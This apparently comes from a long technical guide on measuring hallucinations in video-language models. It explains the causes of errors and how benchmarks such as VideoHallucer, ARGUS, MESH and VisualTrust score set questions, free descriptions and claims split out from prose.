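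The ratio rose with the number of events in a video but showed no consistent relationship with length. Accordingly, the abstract of the CVPR 2026 version of *ELV-Halluc* describes a problem with complex, multi-event videos, whereas it previously described one with long videos. More frames generally improved accuracy but also raised the ratio for most models. Lu and colleagues infer that extra frames create more opportunities to mix up events. However, the ratio can also rise because other errors become rarer, even if the number of mix-ups stays the same.

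Further training provides some evidence that confusion between events is a separate cause. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer true captions over ones with details from other events lowered its ratio from 8.3 to 6.0 percent. When the false details came from outside the video instead, the ratio after training was slightly higher than the original, at 8.6 percent.

This cause has the clearest sign, because the scorer can search the rest of the video for the detail. If the detail appears elsewhere, the claim counts as misplaced, but the model may not have got it from there. It could have guessed the detail from the setting and matched another event by coincidence, particularly if the detail is as common as a black coat.

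### Text on the screen

Text added to a video during editing can be wrong, and a model that reads it correctly may repeat the error. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Text Hijacks Vision* with 6,057 samples, using videos with no added text, with text that matched the picture and with text that contradicted it. When the large open models answered wrongly, their answers matched the added text 60 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the source of the videos. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match about a third of the time.

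For Gemini 3.1 Pro the share was 29 to 46 percent, not far from that level. The paper is inconsistent about how much the text harmed this model. On videos from one source, the main results report a loss of 0.7 percentage points, while the appendix reports a loss of 15.3 points, from 74.1 to 58.8 percent.

*VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,063 cases, each with three versions of one video: one with no added claim, one with a true text claim and one with a false text claim. The question and answer options are the same for all three. The true and false claims have the same design and timing and differ in a single fact, such as "four people" and "three people". Across 11 models, average accuracy was 90.1 percent with no claim, 98.5 percent with a true one and 51.9 percent with a false one. When the false claim was added, 42.8 percent of the answers that had been correct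 without a claim changed to the answer in the false text, and only 0.6 percent changed to another wrong answer.

Some kinds of fact were more vulnerable than others:

| Fact that the false text changed | Example | Correct answers that switched to the false text |
|---|---|---|
| What a thing or place is | A cup becomes a bowl | 29% |
| A visible attribute or state | Red clothing becomes blue | 27% |
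| A count or who belongs to a group | Four people become three | 55% |
| Position or direction | Leftward becomes rightward | 43% |
| Who did what to whom | A boy pulls a girl becomes a girl pulls a boy | 49% |
| Whether it is the same individual or object | The same object becomes a different one | 41% |

The models could perceive the relevant content, since they had answered the same questions correctly without the text. Hiding conflicting material also recovered much of the lost accuracy. Zhu and colleagues built a system that checks a video for contradictions, hides the evidence it rates as less credible and answers from the rest. With false claims on screen, this raised the accuracy of three commercial models from 47–64 percent to 82–85 percent. One of those models reached only 52.4 percent when the system did everything except hide the material.

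The written reasoning of three models is consistent with the experiment, though it may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Depending on the model, the reasoning cited the added text as evidence in 75 to 100 percent of the sampled answers that switched, compared with 4 to 5 percent of those that stayed correct. In many of the switched answers, it mentioned the conflict and gave a reason to dismiss it.

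A scorer can easily spot an error that repeats words on the screen. Home cameras usually add little more than a time and a camera name, so on-screen text is probably a bigger cause of errors in news and social media clips. The scorer's own prompt can also lead a model to report something that isn't there, since "What is the man in the green hat doing?" implies that there is a man.

### Where the explanations compete

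Sethuraman and colleagues distinguish information a model never encoded from information it encoded and then overrode. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the numbers inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B at six stages of processing. If a probe can recover a fact at an early stage but not a late one, the model had the information and lost it. Inside the language model, probes identified whether a video was running forwards or backwards with 67.9 percent accuracy at an early layer and 51.4 percent at a later one, where guessing gives 50 percent. The direction of camera movement was hard to recover at any stage, with a best accuracy of 39.3 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent.

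Added text fits the "overrode" account well, because the models in VisualTrust could answer without that text. A missed frame does not fit, because the model had nothing to override. Guesses from the setting are harder to classify. Sethuraman and colleagues did not probe for people or objects, so their results cannot show whether a model that invents a visitor failed to encode the empty driveway or encoded it but ignored it. A failed probe also shows only that a simple classifier could not find the information.

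A model can also receive a frame but give it little weight because of its position. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) identifies an "anchor" frame that dominates a model's attention. In two older models, the anchor stayed in almost the same position even after the researchers replaced that frame with a black one. In the model's output, an error caused by this positional bias could look exactly like one caused by a missed frame.

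Storytelling and confusion between events also overlap. In *Unstitching the Chimera*, Yang, Tang and colleagues describe models that join real segments from unrelated chains of events into one continuous story. The story includes details from the wrong event, as in ELV-Halluc, and falsely connects events, as in NOAH. It is unclear whether the model mixes up the segments and then writes a story around them, or moves them to fit a story.

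### Tracing a single error

Suppose a model describes the driveway clip with the sentence "A delivery driver hands the woman a box." There is no driver, and she takes the box from the van herself. All five causes could produce this sentence:

| Possible cause | How it could produce the driver | What to change before running the model again |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unreadable frames | No sampled frame shows her taking the box | Shift the sampling times but keep the number of frames |
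| The setting | Vans and porches often appear with delivery drivers | Use footage of the same van and driveway without the woman or the box |
| The story | The box seems to need somebody to bring it | Describe the frames before and after she has the box separately |
| Another event | A driver called earlier in a longer recording | Remove the earlier visit |
| Text on the screen | An app has added "Package delivered" to the picture | Mask the text |

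The scorer should run each version several times, because a model's wording can change between runs even when the video does not. Removing an earlier visit also shortens the video, which can change which frames the system samples. The scorer should keep the remaining frames the same if the system allows it, though many commercial services do not.

Even if one change removes an error, the error may have had more than one cause. The model may have invented the driver because the frames skipped the moment when the woman took the box and the words "Package delivered" suggested how she got it. Either supplying the missing frame or masking the text might then remove the driver, because the error needed both conditions. Repeating one change across many clips is more informative. If masking the text lowers the rate of invented people from 10 to 6 percent, the text contributed to about four percentage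 points of the errors, although the scorer still cannot tell which other causes contributed to each error.

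## Choosing between set questions and free descriptions

To measure how often a model makes these errors, a scorer can ask it set questions with known answers, such as "Is there a child by the van?", or ask it to describe the video and then check the description. Set questions test whether a model accepts or rejects a statement somebody else wrote, while free descriptions show what it reports without suggestions. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, yet researchers publish both kinds of result as hallucination scores.

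### Paired yes/no questions

VideoHallucer, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, contains 1,000 pairs of questions. The "basic" question in each pair is about something true of the video, so the right answer is yes. The "hallucinated" question is about something false, so the right answer is no. For the driveway clip, a pair might be "Is there a dog in the video?" and "Is there a cat in the video?" A model earns credit only if it answers both correctly, which removes any reward for always saying yes:

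| Way of answering | Basic questions right | Hallucinated questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always no | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss for each question | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If each question counted separately, all three would score 50 percent. The coin toss gets both questions right in a quarter of the pairs because it has a one-in-two chance on each. One early model, Video-ChatGPT, matched the first row exactly on questions about the order and length of events. Across all the questions, it correctly answered 92.8 percent of the basic ones and 10.4 percent of the hallucinated ones, but it got both right in only 6.4 percent of the pairs.

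The three figures can also be combined. If a model gets exactly one question in a pair right, it must have given the same answer to both. The share of pairs where this happened is:

same answer to both = basic + hallucinated − 2 × pairs right

For Video-ChatGPT this is 92.8 + 10.4 − 12.8, or about 90 percent. GPT-4o got 75.1 percent of the basic questions, 74.2 percent of the hallucinated ones and 53.3 percent of the pairs right, so it gave the same answer to both questions in about 43 percent of pairs. It got both wrong in only 4 percent, so it rarely had the facts the wrong way round and failed mostly by treating the true and false versions alike. People got 85 percent of the pairs right and gave the same answer to both questions in about 9 percent.

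A pair score is not the error rate to expect in ordinary use, because the false questions are difficult on purpose. For objects, annotators chose a false object that looked similar to the real one. For details such as counts and colours, they took two similar clips and wrote questions about a difference between them.

The set-up also affects the score. Wang and colleagues reported 17.8 percent for Video-LLaVA, while *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* reports 27.9 percent for the same model. Because one model's score can differ by ten points between papers, it is safer to compare only models that the same researchers tested in the same way. This caution applies to the later paper's score of 52.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, which is close to GPT-4o's score from 2024.

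### What a right answer does not prove

A model can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the video. Rawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a subset of VideoHallucer's questions without the footage, and it got 32.52 percent of the pairs right. In one category, which adds false claims to questions about instructional videos, it got 61.33 percent. Those claims contradict general knowledge, so a model can reject many of them without the video. The sensible baseline for a set of questions is therefore the score the same model gets from the text alone, which may be well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

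Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, a still-image model, only the middle frame of each video. It got 61.5 percent of the pairs about objects and their relations right, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4o and 60 percent for the best open video model, which both received more frames. The videos in this category average seven seconds, so the middle frame probably shows most of what matters. A good score in this category does not show that a model can keep track of who enters and leaves a driveway over several minutes.

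Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, checked whether long videos supported the correct answers that three systems gave about them. Depending on the system, 42 to 65 percent of the correct answers lacked enough visual evidence. The exact figures are uncertain, because the check was automatic and used only a few frames from each video. On another collection of long videos, the same check found hallucinations in nearly every answer from each system.

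Scores also depend on the format of the question. In *VidHalluc* (2025), most models scored at least 20 percent higher on multiple-choice questions than on yes/no questions about the same action in the same video. Because one of the options in a multiple-choice question is true, the model only has to pick the most likely one, whereas a yes/no question requires it to decide whether a single statement is true.

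*VidHal* (Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a format closer to description. Each of its 1,000 videos has one correct caption and two false ones, one further from the truth than the other, and the model has to rank all three. Some of the false captions get a count wrong. GPT-4o wrote the captions, and when people ranked a sample of 100 sets, the majority agreed with the intended order in 87 percent of them. Ranking can show whether a model recognises that one error is worse than another, but the model is still judging captions it did not write.

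### Matching features to the right person

Set questions are particularly useful for errors that are rare or hard to find in ordinary descriptions. One of these is attributing an action to the wrong person, which needs at least two people in view. In *MESH*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built questions about such errors from television scenes. They identified each character by visible features, such as gender, glasses, and the type and colour of clothing, then paired the features with an action and changed one part to make a false statement.

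Suppose the driveway clip shows a woman in a blue coat carrying a box and a man in a red jacket closing the van. The main kinds of false statement would look like this:

| What changes | False statement |
|---|---|
| The person, using features from another clip | "A man in a grey suit is carrying a box" |
| The action, using one from another clip | "A woman in a blue coat is playing a guitar" |
| The action, using a similar one | "A woman in a blue coat is opening a box" |
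| The person, using somebody else in the same clip | "A man in a red jacket is carrying a box" |

A model can reject the man in the grey suit by detecting that no such person is visible, but to reject the man in the red jacket it has to identify which of two visible people has the box. The models did worse on these swaps and on similar actions than on people or actions from other clips. They also had difficulty identifying which person in a group was speaking, but little difficulty rejecting a speaker who was not in the scene. Across the whole benchmark, accuracy fell from 90.1 percent on basic questions to 73.4 percent on advanced ones for InternVL2.5-78B, and from 83.8 to 58.7 percent for GPT-4o. The advanced questions also cover fine details of appearance, so the drop does not measure the effect of swaps alone.

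Only 240 of the roughly 17,600 yes/no action questions in MESH involve swaps, so the average score on action questions would barely reflect them. Anyone using MESH to test for mistaken identity should look at the swap score separately.

The object questions have a different weakness. Their absent objects come from other kinds of places, so a question about a restaurant scene might mention a bed, and a model that guesses from the setting would correctly answer no. POPE's questions about likely but absent objects better test whether a model invents objects that fit the scene, such as a parked car in an empty driveway.

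MESH also scores each yes/no question separately, so a model's tendency to answer yes can affect the results. LLaVA-NV-32B answered yes to 86 percent of the object questions, although yes was the correct answer to only about half. Its accuracy was 63.0 percent on those questions and 81.4 percent on the multiple-choice version, which had no yes option.

### One chameleon or two

Rawal and colleagues give an example of a model that answers a question correctly and then describes the same thing incorrectly. When asked about a clip of a chameleon, LLaVA-OneVision-7B confirmed that there was one, but it wrote that there were two when it described the clip.

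One possible reason is that the question supplied the number and directed the model to check it. When writing a description, the model has to decide what to mention and work out the count itself, and the words it has already written influence the next ones. A single example cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows that a model can answer a question about a count correctly and still describe the video incorrectly.

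Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of test by giving LLaVA-1.5 both questions and caption requests for 100 photographs. Accuracy on the questions correlated at 0.477 with how much of the picture the captions covered, but only at −0.139 with CHAIR, which measures invented objects. They concluded that their questions were a reliable alternative to checking captions, but question accuracy would explain only about 2 percent of the variation in CHAIR scores. The stronger correlation concerns completeness rather than invention, and the experiment used one model and no videos.

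Set questions also cover only the errors their author thought of. Probably nobody would have written a question in advance to catch the Home Brief's claim that somebody sat down to look into a box.

### How ARGUS scores a description

ARGUS, a benchmark by Rawal and colleagues, uses free descriptions of 500 videos that average 26 seconds. Each video has a reference description, 477 words long on average. The prompt is "Describe the video in great detail." GPT-4o then judges the model's description sentence by sentence against the reference, without seeing the video.

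For each sentence, the judge records three things:

- The type: a summary, a visual description or an action.
- The verdict: the reference entails the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.
- The line of the reference that supports the sentence, if there is one.

Each contradicted or undetermined sentence adds a penalty of 1, and an entailed sentence adds none. Each pair of entailed actions in the wrong order adds 0.1. An algorithm looks for the matching between the two texts with the lowest total penalty. If one action is out of order with more than ten others, for example, the algorithm counts it as a false sentence, because a penalty of 1 is lower than the sum for all the pairs.

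Longer descriptions have more opportunities for error, so the benchmark divides the total by a maximum:

hallucination cost = total cost ÷ [(n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1) ÷ 2]

Here n is the number of sentences and d is the number of entailed actions. The first part of the maximum is a penalty of 1 for every sentence that is not an entailed action. The second part is the penalty if all the entailed actions were in reverse order, since d actions form d(d − 1) ÷ 2 pairs.

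Suppose the reference for the original driveway clip reads: "A van is parked in the driveway. A woman takes a box from the van. She carries it to the porch. A dog crosses the lawn." A model writes these six sentences:

| Sentence | Type | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van is parked in the driveway. | Visual description | Entailed | 0 |
| A woman takes a box from the van. | Action | Entailed | 0 |
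| A dog crosses the lawn. | Action | Entailed | 0 |
| The woman carries the box to the porch. | Action | Entailed, but should come before the dog | 0.1 |
| A child stands by the van. | Visual description | Undetermined | 1 |
| A bicycle leans against the porch. | Visual description | Undetermined | 1 |

The total cost is 2.1. With six sentences and three entailed actions, the maximum is (6 − 3) + 0.1 × 3 = 3.3. The hallucination cost is 2.1 ÷ 3.3, or about 64 percent, although only two of the six sentences (33 percent) lack support in the reference.

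To measure omissions, ARGUS swaps the roles of the two texts and checks whether the model's description entails each sentence of the reference. In this example it entails all four, so the model left nothing out, but the order penalty still produces an omission cost of 0.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 8 percent.

### Reading the ARGUS scores

Most of the gap between 64 and 33 percent comes from how the formula treats correct actions. They add nothing to the first part of the maximum and usually only a little to the second, so they lower the score less than other correct sentences do. The score in the example would have been 33 percent (2 ÷ 6) if all four supported sentences had been visual descriptions, and 77 percent (2 ÷ 2.6) if all four had been actions in the right order. A description with two unsupported sentences and one correct action scores 100 percent, the same as one with nothing correct.

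This effect eventually reverses because the order penalty grows quickly with the number of actions. If there are 21 entailed actions and they are in the right order, the cost equals the share of unsupported sentences. With fewer entailed actions the cost is usually higher than that share, and with more it is lower.

This makes the published scores easy to misread. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost of the 23 models in the original paper, at 41 percent, followed by GPT-4o at about 44 percent. InternVL2-4B had the highest, at 80 percent. One chart's caption describes Gemini's result as "up to 40% hallucinated content", but the formula does not measure a share of content. The proportion of unsupported sentences was probably lower, but calculating it from the score would require knowing how many correct actions each description contained. The formula could also affect the ranking,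 since a model that describes more actions correctly can score worse than one that mostly describes the scenery.

Other sources of variation seem smaller. In a test on 50 clips, rewording the request changed four models' average scores by at most about two points, whereas CHAIR scores can change a lot with the wording. In a separate study, people agreed with the judge about 91 percent of the time, and most disagreements were about fine visual details.

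Gong and colleagues tested five open models more recently and found hallucination costs of 51 to 66 percent and omission costs of 82 to 84 percent. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) used ARGUS to test methods that save computing time by discarding visual tokens. When one method, FastVid, kept only 10 percent of the tokens, the model's hallucination cost fell from 55.1 to 51.5 percent, but its omission cost rose from 73.3 to 79.0 percent. Because the model was also leaving out more, the lower hallucination cost alone doesn't show that it became more truthful.

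*Vript* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same trade-off in an earlier test, Vript-HAL. The test extracts the nouns and verbs from a model's caption and compares them with those in reference captions of about 250 words. BLIP2's precision was 77.9 percent, slightly above GPT-4V's 77.3 percent. BLIP2 made few mistakes because it wrote very little, and its recall was only 2.5 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for GPT-4V.

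Like CHAIR, Vript-HAL cannot check counts or positions. It counts words with similar meanings as matches, and several words in a caption can match the same reference word. When the researchers applied the method to another dataset with very short references, some recall scores exceeded 100 percent.

### True details that the reference leaves out

The bicycle in the example might really be there, leaning against the porch throughout the clip, but the person who wrote the reference did not think it worth mentioning. The judge has only the reference, so it marks the sentence about the bicycle as undetermined and adds a cost of 1, exactly as it does for the invented child. If the reference had included the bicycle, the hallucination cost would have been 1.1 ÷ 3.3, or 33 percent, so omitting that one sentence nearly doubled the measured error.

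Any reference description can leave open a claim that the footage would easily settle, however good the judge is. Its writers choose what to include, and even 477 words cannot cover every object in a busy 26-second clip. A model that mentions more background details is therefore more likely to lose points for true statements. In ARGUS, longer captions had somewhat higher hallucination costs, with a correlation of 0.32. Some of that may come from true details that the references omit, although longer captions also give a model more chances to invent things.

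A model can have an advantage if it tends to describe the same things as the person or model that wrote the reference caption. GPT-4V wrote the captions in the Vript dataset, and people corrected the ones used for testing. GPT-4V was also one of the best models on Vript-HAL. The corrections would remove false details but not necessarily add everything that GPT-4V tends to leave out.

Reporting contradicted and undetermined sentences separately distinguishes probable errors from claims that need checking against the video. If the reference mentions one woman and the model describes two, the sentence is contradicted and probably wrong, unless the reference is wrong. If the model describes a bicycle that the reference doesn't mention, the sentence is undetermined and somebody has to look at the video. Checking only the undetermined sentences is much less work than checking the whole description,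 but it misses any sentence that the judge accepted because the reference contained the same mistake.

Scoring whole sentences is also coarse. "A woman in a red coat carries a box to the porch" counts as one error if only the colour is wrong, the same as a sentence about a person who does not exist. Splitting sentences into claims avoids this, but it does not add details missing from the reference.

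### When benchmarks disagree

Gong and colleagues ran the same five open models on three hallucination benchmarks. The results include ELV-Halluc, which uses pairs of true and false captions to test whether models mix up events:

| Model | ARGUS hallucination cost (lower is better) | VideoHallucer pairs right | ELV-Halluc pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2% (1st) | 49.6% (1st) | 14.2% (2nd) |
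| EVA | 53.1% (2nd) | 39.1% (5th) | 0.6% (5th) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.5% (3rd) | 46.6% (3rd) | 8.1% (4th) |
| VideoMind-7B | 55.6% (4th) | 46.8% (2nd) | 11.4% (3rd) |
| Video-R1 | 66.2% (5th) | 42.6% (4th) | 15.2% (1st) |

EVA ranks second on ARGUS and last on ELV-Halluc, while Video-R1 ranks last on ARGUS and first on ELV-Halluc. Some differences in rank mean little, such as the one between Qwen2-VL-7B and VideoMind-7B, which are only 0.1 points apart on ARGUS. The results for EVA and Video-R1 are too far apart to dismiss that way.

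On VideoHallucer, EVA answered 88 percent of the basic questions correctly but only 46 percent of the hallucinated ones, so it often agreed with false suggestions. A request for a description contains no such suggestions, which may be why EVA did comparatively well on ARGUS. The difference may also come from the videos, because each benchmark uses its own, and comparing benchmarks cannot separate the effect of the footage from that of the format.

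EVA's 0.6 percent on ELV-Halluc is stranger, because random answers would score 25 percent. Lu and colleagues note that giving both captions the same answer can push scores as low as 1 percent. Gong and colleagues suggest that the metric may not suit EVA, which calls tools to search a video before answering. A score that far below chance is a reason to read some of the model's answers before drawing conclusions about its ability.

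### Which test to use

The choice depends on what the scorer wants to learn:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How often do a product's descriptions contain invented people? | Free descriptions of footage like the product's, checked against that footage |
| How much do the descriptions leave out? | Free descriptions, checked against a list of required facts |
| Does the model confuse two people in the same clip? | Set questions that swap their features or actions |
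| Has an update made the model worse at counting? | The same paired questions before and after the update |
| Will the model agree when a user asks about a visitor who never came? | Paired questions about real and absent visitors |

For a home camera that writes daily summaries, the main result must come from scoring free descriptions, because those are what the owner reads. A benchmark of cooking videos or television scenes can help narrow down a list of models, but it doesn't measure how often they make errors on footage of driveways at night. If owners can also ask questions about their recordings, that feature needs its own test.

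An automatic judge usually costs less than having people write good references or check the footage. Lee and colleagues had language models judge 9,000 captions for both hallucination and omission, in 18,000 requests. This cost about $240 with GPT-4o, or less than three cents a caption, and about $20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Set questions also require careful writing, but a program can then score the answers without a judge.

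Using both tests on the same clip can help explain an error. The scorer should get the description first and ask the questions in a new session, so that neither test influences the other. Suppose the model describes two chameleons in a clip that shows one. The scorer can then ask "Is there exactly one chameleon?" and "Are there exactly two chameleons?" If the model answers yes and then no, it can get the count right when asked directly, so the error probably arose while it was writing the description. If it answers no and then yes, it may have misread the frames. The same answer to both questions would show only that the model cannot reliably tell the two statements apart.

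## Splitting a description into claims that can be checked

A model writes its description as prose, so the scorer has to decide what to count. Take the sentence "A woman in a red coat carries a box to the porch" again, with a coat that is really blue. The scorer can record that mistake in four ways:

| Unit | What the scorer records |
|---|---|
| Whole description | The description contains an error |
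| Sentence | This sentence is wrong |
| Claim | "The woman wears a red coat" is false, but "She carries a box to the porch" is true |
| Word span | The word "red" is wrong |

### Whole descriptions and sentences

*VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of sentence-level errors in five models' descriptions of 500 videos, which last from four seconds to 90 minutes. People labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. Removing the unknown ones left about 64,000 sentences.

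| Model | Sentences per description | Descriptions with at least one wrong sentence | Average share of wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 | 91.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 24 | 94.0% | 26.5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 11 | 85.6% | 39.5% |
| Keye-VL 1.5 8B | 38 | 92.6% | 40.6% |
| video-SALMONN 2+ 72B | 38 | 92.2% | 44.9% |

Scoring whole descriptions makes InternVL3.5 look like the most accurate model because it wrote the shortest descriptions, so each one had fewer chances to contain an error. But its sentences were wrong much more often than Gemini's. The whole description is a poor unit for scoring long descriptions, because nearly all of them contain a mistake.

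Judging sentences was not easy for people either. Annotators gave the same label 76.4 percent of the time, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues settled the disputed cases themselves. Models did much worse when asked to find the wrong sentences. Gemini 3 Flash with the sound on did best. On average, 54.7 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong, and it found 39.9 percent of the wrong ones. Its F1, which combines these two measures, was 41.7. On descriptions Gemini had written, its F1 was only 21.9.

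A sentence error rate also depends on how many claims the model puts into each sentence. Suppose one claim in ten is false and the errors are independent. The chance that a sentence with three claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A model that wrote one claim per sentence would have a sentence error rate of 10 percent with the same accuracy per claim. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) objects to sentence scoring because it favours unnaturally short sentences.

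Martin and colleagues also compared their method, which checks claims, with methods that check citations sentence by sentence. For reports written from text sources, they ranked the competing systems by each method and compared the rankings with people's. On a scale where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 79.2 for claims and 66.3 for sentences. Agreement was higher for claims even though people had judged whole sentences. For articles written from videos, agreement with people's checks against the footage was 26.7 for claims and −3.3 for sentences. The methods differ in other ways too, so checking claims may not explain the whole difference. The 26.7 is also low, which they attribute mainly to the automatic judge.

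The evidence from training is less clear. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of one captioning model with different rewards. On a test that compares a caption's events with those in a reference, rewarding the whole caption led to an F1 of 37.4, and a simple reward for claims led to 38.8. On a second test, however, the simple claim reward led to more answers that conflicted with the video, 16.6 percent against 15.7 percent. Their full method, CuRe, beat the whole-caption reward on both tests, with an F1 of 41.4 and 13.8 percent conflicting answers. CuRe also changes how much credit each true claim receives, so splitting alone does not account for the improvement.

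### Marking the wrong words

The smallest unit is a span of words. For *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025) collected 1,167 video-caption pairs in which the one-sentence caption has at least one error. In one example, the caption says that a man is playing the drums in the school, but the video shows a woman and does not show where she is. The annotators would mark "man" as contradictory and "in the school" as invented, their term for anything that cannot be confirmed from the video. They then made the smallest edit that removed each error.

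The researchers tested models on 500 of these captions. VideoLLaMA3 did best, after training on captions into which a language model had inserted errors:

| Measure | VideoLLaMA3 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked tokens that were wrong | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| Share of wrong tokens that it marked | 1.6% | 34.3% |
| F0.5, which combines these and favours the first | 6.7 | 57.2 |
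| Spans with exactly the right boundaries | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Spans that overlapped a wrong one | 2.1% | 45.6% |
| All tokens labelled correctly | 78.5% | 82.9% |

The last row is misleading. The other figures imply that about 21 percent of the tokens were wrong, so a model that marked nothing would label about 79 percent correctly. Every test caption also contained an error, so the results do not show how often the trained model would mark words in a correct caption.

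Spans show a reader where a mistake is, but they are awkward to check. An annotator can't tell from a video whether "left" is true without knowing what is to the left of what. Two annotators can also agree about an error but mark different words. If a caption puts a woman to the left of a dog and she is actually to the left of a bicycle, one annotator might mark "dog" and another "to the left of a dog", and the two spans would fail an exact match. It is simpler to judge claims first and then mark the words responsible for each false one.

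### From prose to a list of claims

Here is an invented description of a street scene:

> Four people wait at a bus stop, and a woman in a red coat stands to the left of a dog [0:04–0:09]. A cyclist passes behind the people [0:15–0:18]. A blue van is parked opposite. They are probably going to work.

In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a four-part procedure for turning text like this into claims. They developed it for MuRGAT, a test of whether models cite the right evidence when they answer questions about videos.

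The procedure keeps sentences about observable actions, objects, sounds and on-screen text, including statements that something is absent. It removes conclusions, general knowledge and opinions, but keeps sentences that mix these with observable content. In the example, the first three sentences are observable, and the fourth is an inference about where the people are going.

A statement that contains "probably" can still be a claim to check. "There is probably a child behind the van" is about who is there, and if it were removed from the list because of the hedge, an invented child would go unscored. Real inferences can stay on the list under their own label.

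Each claim has to make sense without the sentences around it, so pronouns and other vague references are replaced with what they refer to. "They" becomes "the four people", and "opposite" becomes "opposite the bus stop". The instructions in MuRGAT allow these replacements to use only information from earlier in the text. For example, if a man enters in one sentence and is identified as a doctor in the next, the first claim remains "a man enters".

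They also ask for the shortest noun that identifies the right thing. If every claim about the woman called her "the woman in the red coat", a mistake about the coat could make all of them false. But if the scene has two women, the coat may be the only way to tell them apart. The judge should then use the coat to find the right woman and not score it again.

The splitter removes phrases such as "the video shows" and separates combined properties and actions, so "he runs and jumps" becomes two claims. It must not settle anything the description leaves open. The example doesn't say whether the woman is one of the four people, so "one of the four people wears a red coat" would be a claim the model never made.

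**Copy the citation.** Every claim keeps the time range of the sentence it came from. The result for the bus stop is:

| | Claim | Cited segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four people wait at a bus stop | 0:04–0:09 |
| 2 | A woman wears a red coat | 0:04–0:09 |
| 3 | There is a dog | 0:04–0:09 |
| 4 | The woman is to the left of the dog | 0:04–0:09 |
| 5 | A cyclist passes | 0:15–0:18 |
| 6 | The cyclist is behind the people at the bus stop | 0:15–0:18 |
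| Uncited | A blue van is parked opposite the bus stop | None |
| Inference | The four people are probably going to work | None |

The claim about the van is checkable, but its sentence cites no segment to check it against. MuRGAT counts missing citations separately and does not split such sentences. Someone measuring hallucination should still keep the claim on the list, because the van may not exist.

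Another way to get a list of claims is to ask the video-language model to write it. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, told their system to write each claim as a single statement that a judge could call supported or unsupported. On one set of news videos, the share of its claims that matched the reference rose from 49.1 to 80.8 percent. On another set it rose from 85.9 to 94.0 percent, but the share of the reference that the system covered fell from 84.5 to 62.0 percent. Asking for claims can therefore change what a model reports, so it can't replace splitting the prose that a product shows its users.

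### How accurately models do the splitting

To test the procedure, Wan and colleagues had people annotate 80 answers from four models. The 600 sentences produced about 2,050 claims, or 3.4 per sentence. The researchers then compared several models' work with the annotations. Gemini 3 Pro had the best results:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Finding the checkable sentences | 84.2 |
| Splitting, after a separate step to replace pronouns | 81.8 |
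| Splitting without replacing pronouns | 79.8 |
| Replacing pronouns and splitting in one step | 78.8 |
| Giving each claim the right citations | 86.4 |

The first score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on checkable sentences and the accuracy on the rest, so guessing would score 50. Gemini 3 Pro did best when the prompt required it to give its reasoning before its verdict. People also find it hard to tell which claims are checkable. Two annotators agreed only 73.7 percent of the time, and the researchers kept any claim that either had accepted. Any hallucination in a sentence the model wrongly removes goes uncounted, and the judge will probably count a wrongly kept inference as unsupported.

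The splitting scores are F1 scores based on shared words. The researchers matched each of the model's claims to the most similar claim in the human list, then did the same in the other direction. "She is left of the dog" and "She is right of the dog" share five of their six words, so a claim with the position reversed would score 83. A score of 81.8 therefore does not mean that 82 percent of the claims were right. The annotators started from a draft by Gemini 3 Pro and corrected it, which may have helped that model.

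Skipping the pronoun step lowered scores slightly in all five models tested. Giving a model the whole answer at once, instead of one sentence at a time, also lowered scores. With the full procedure, this change reduced Gemini 3 Pro's score from 81.8 to 80.1 and GPT-5.2's from 81.2 to 73.3. The best arrangement is to give the model earlier sentences so it can replace pronouns, then have it split one sentence at a time.

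### Four ways to spoil a claim

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* argues that good claims are faithful to the original sentence, cover all of it and are as small as possible. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) also warns that splitting can add statements that the text never made or lose ones that it did. Descriptions of people and objects are vulnerable to four mistakes in particular:

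| Mistake | Bad result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the citation | "A cyclist passes", with no time | "A cyclist passes", 0:15–0:18 |
| Splitting until nothing is left | "The woman wears something" | "A woman wears a red coat" |
| Separating a count from what it counts | "There are four" and "People wait" | "Four people wait at a bus stop" |
| Separating a position from its landmark | "The woman is on the left" | "The woman is to the left of the dog" |

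Even Gemini 3 Pro gave about one claim in seven the wrong list of citations. This makes the description look worse than it is, because the judge then looks in the wrong place or has nowhere to look. Ordinary software is better suited to copying citations, since it can attach all of a sentence's citations to every claim split from it. This may not work when citations appear in the middle of a sentence, because each one may belong to a different claim, but only 18 of the 600 sentences in MuRGAT were like this. Another 71 had several citations together at the end, and the annotators had applied all of them to every claim in the sentence.

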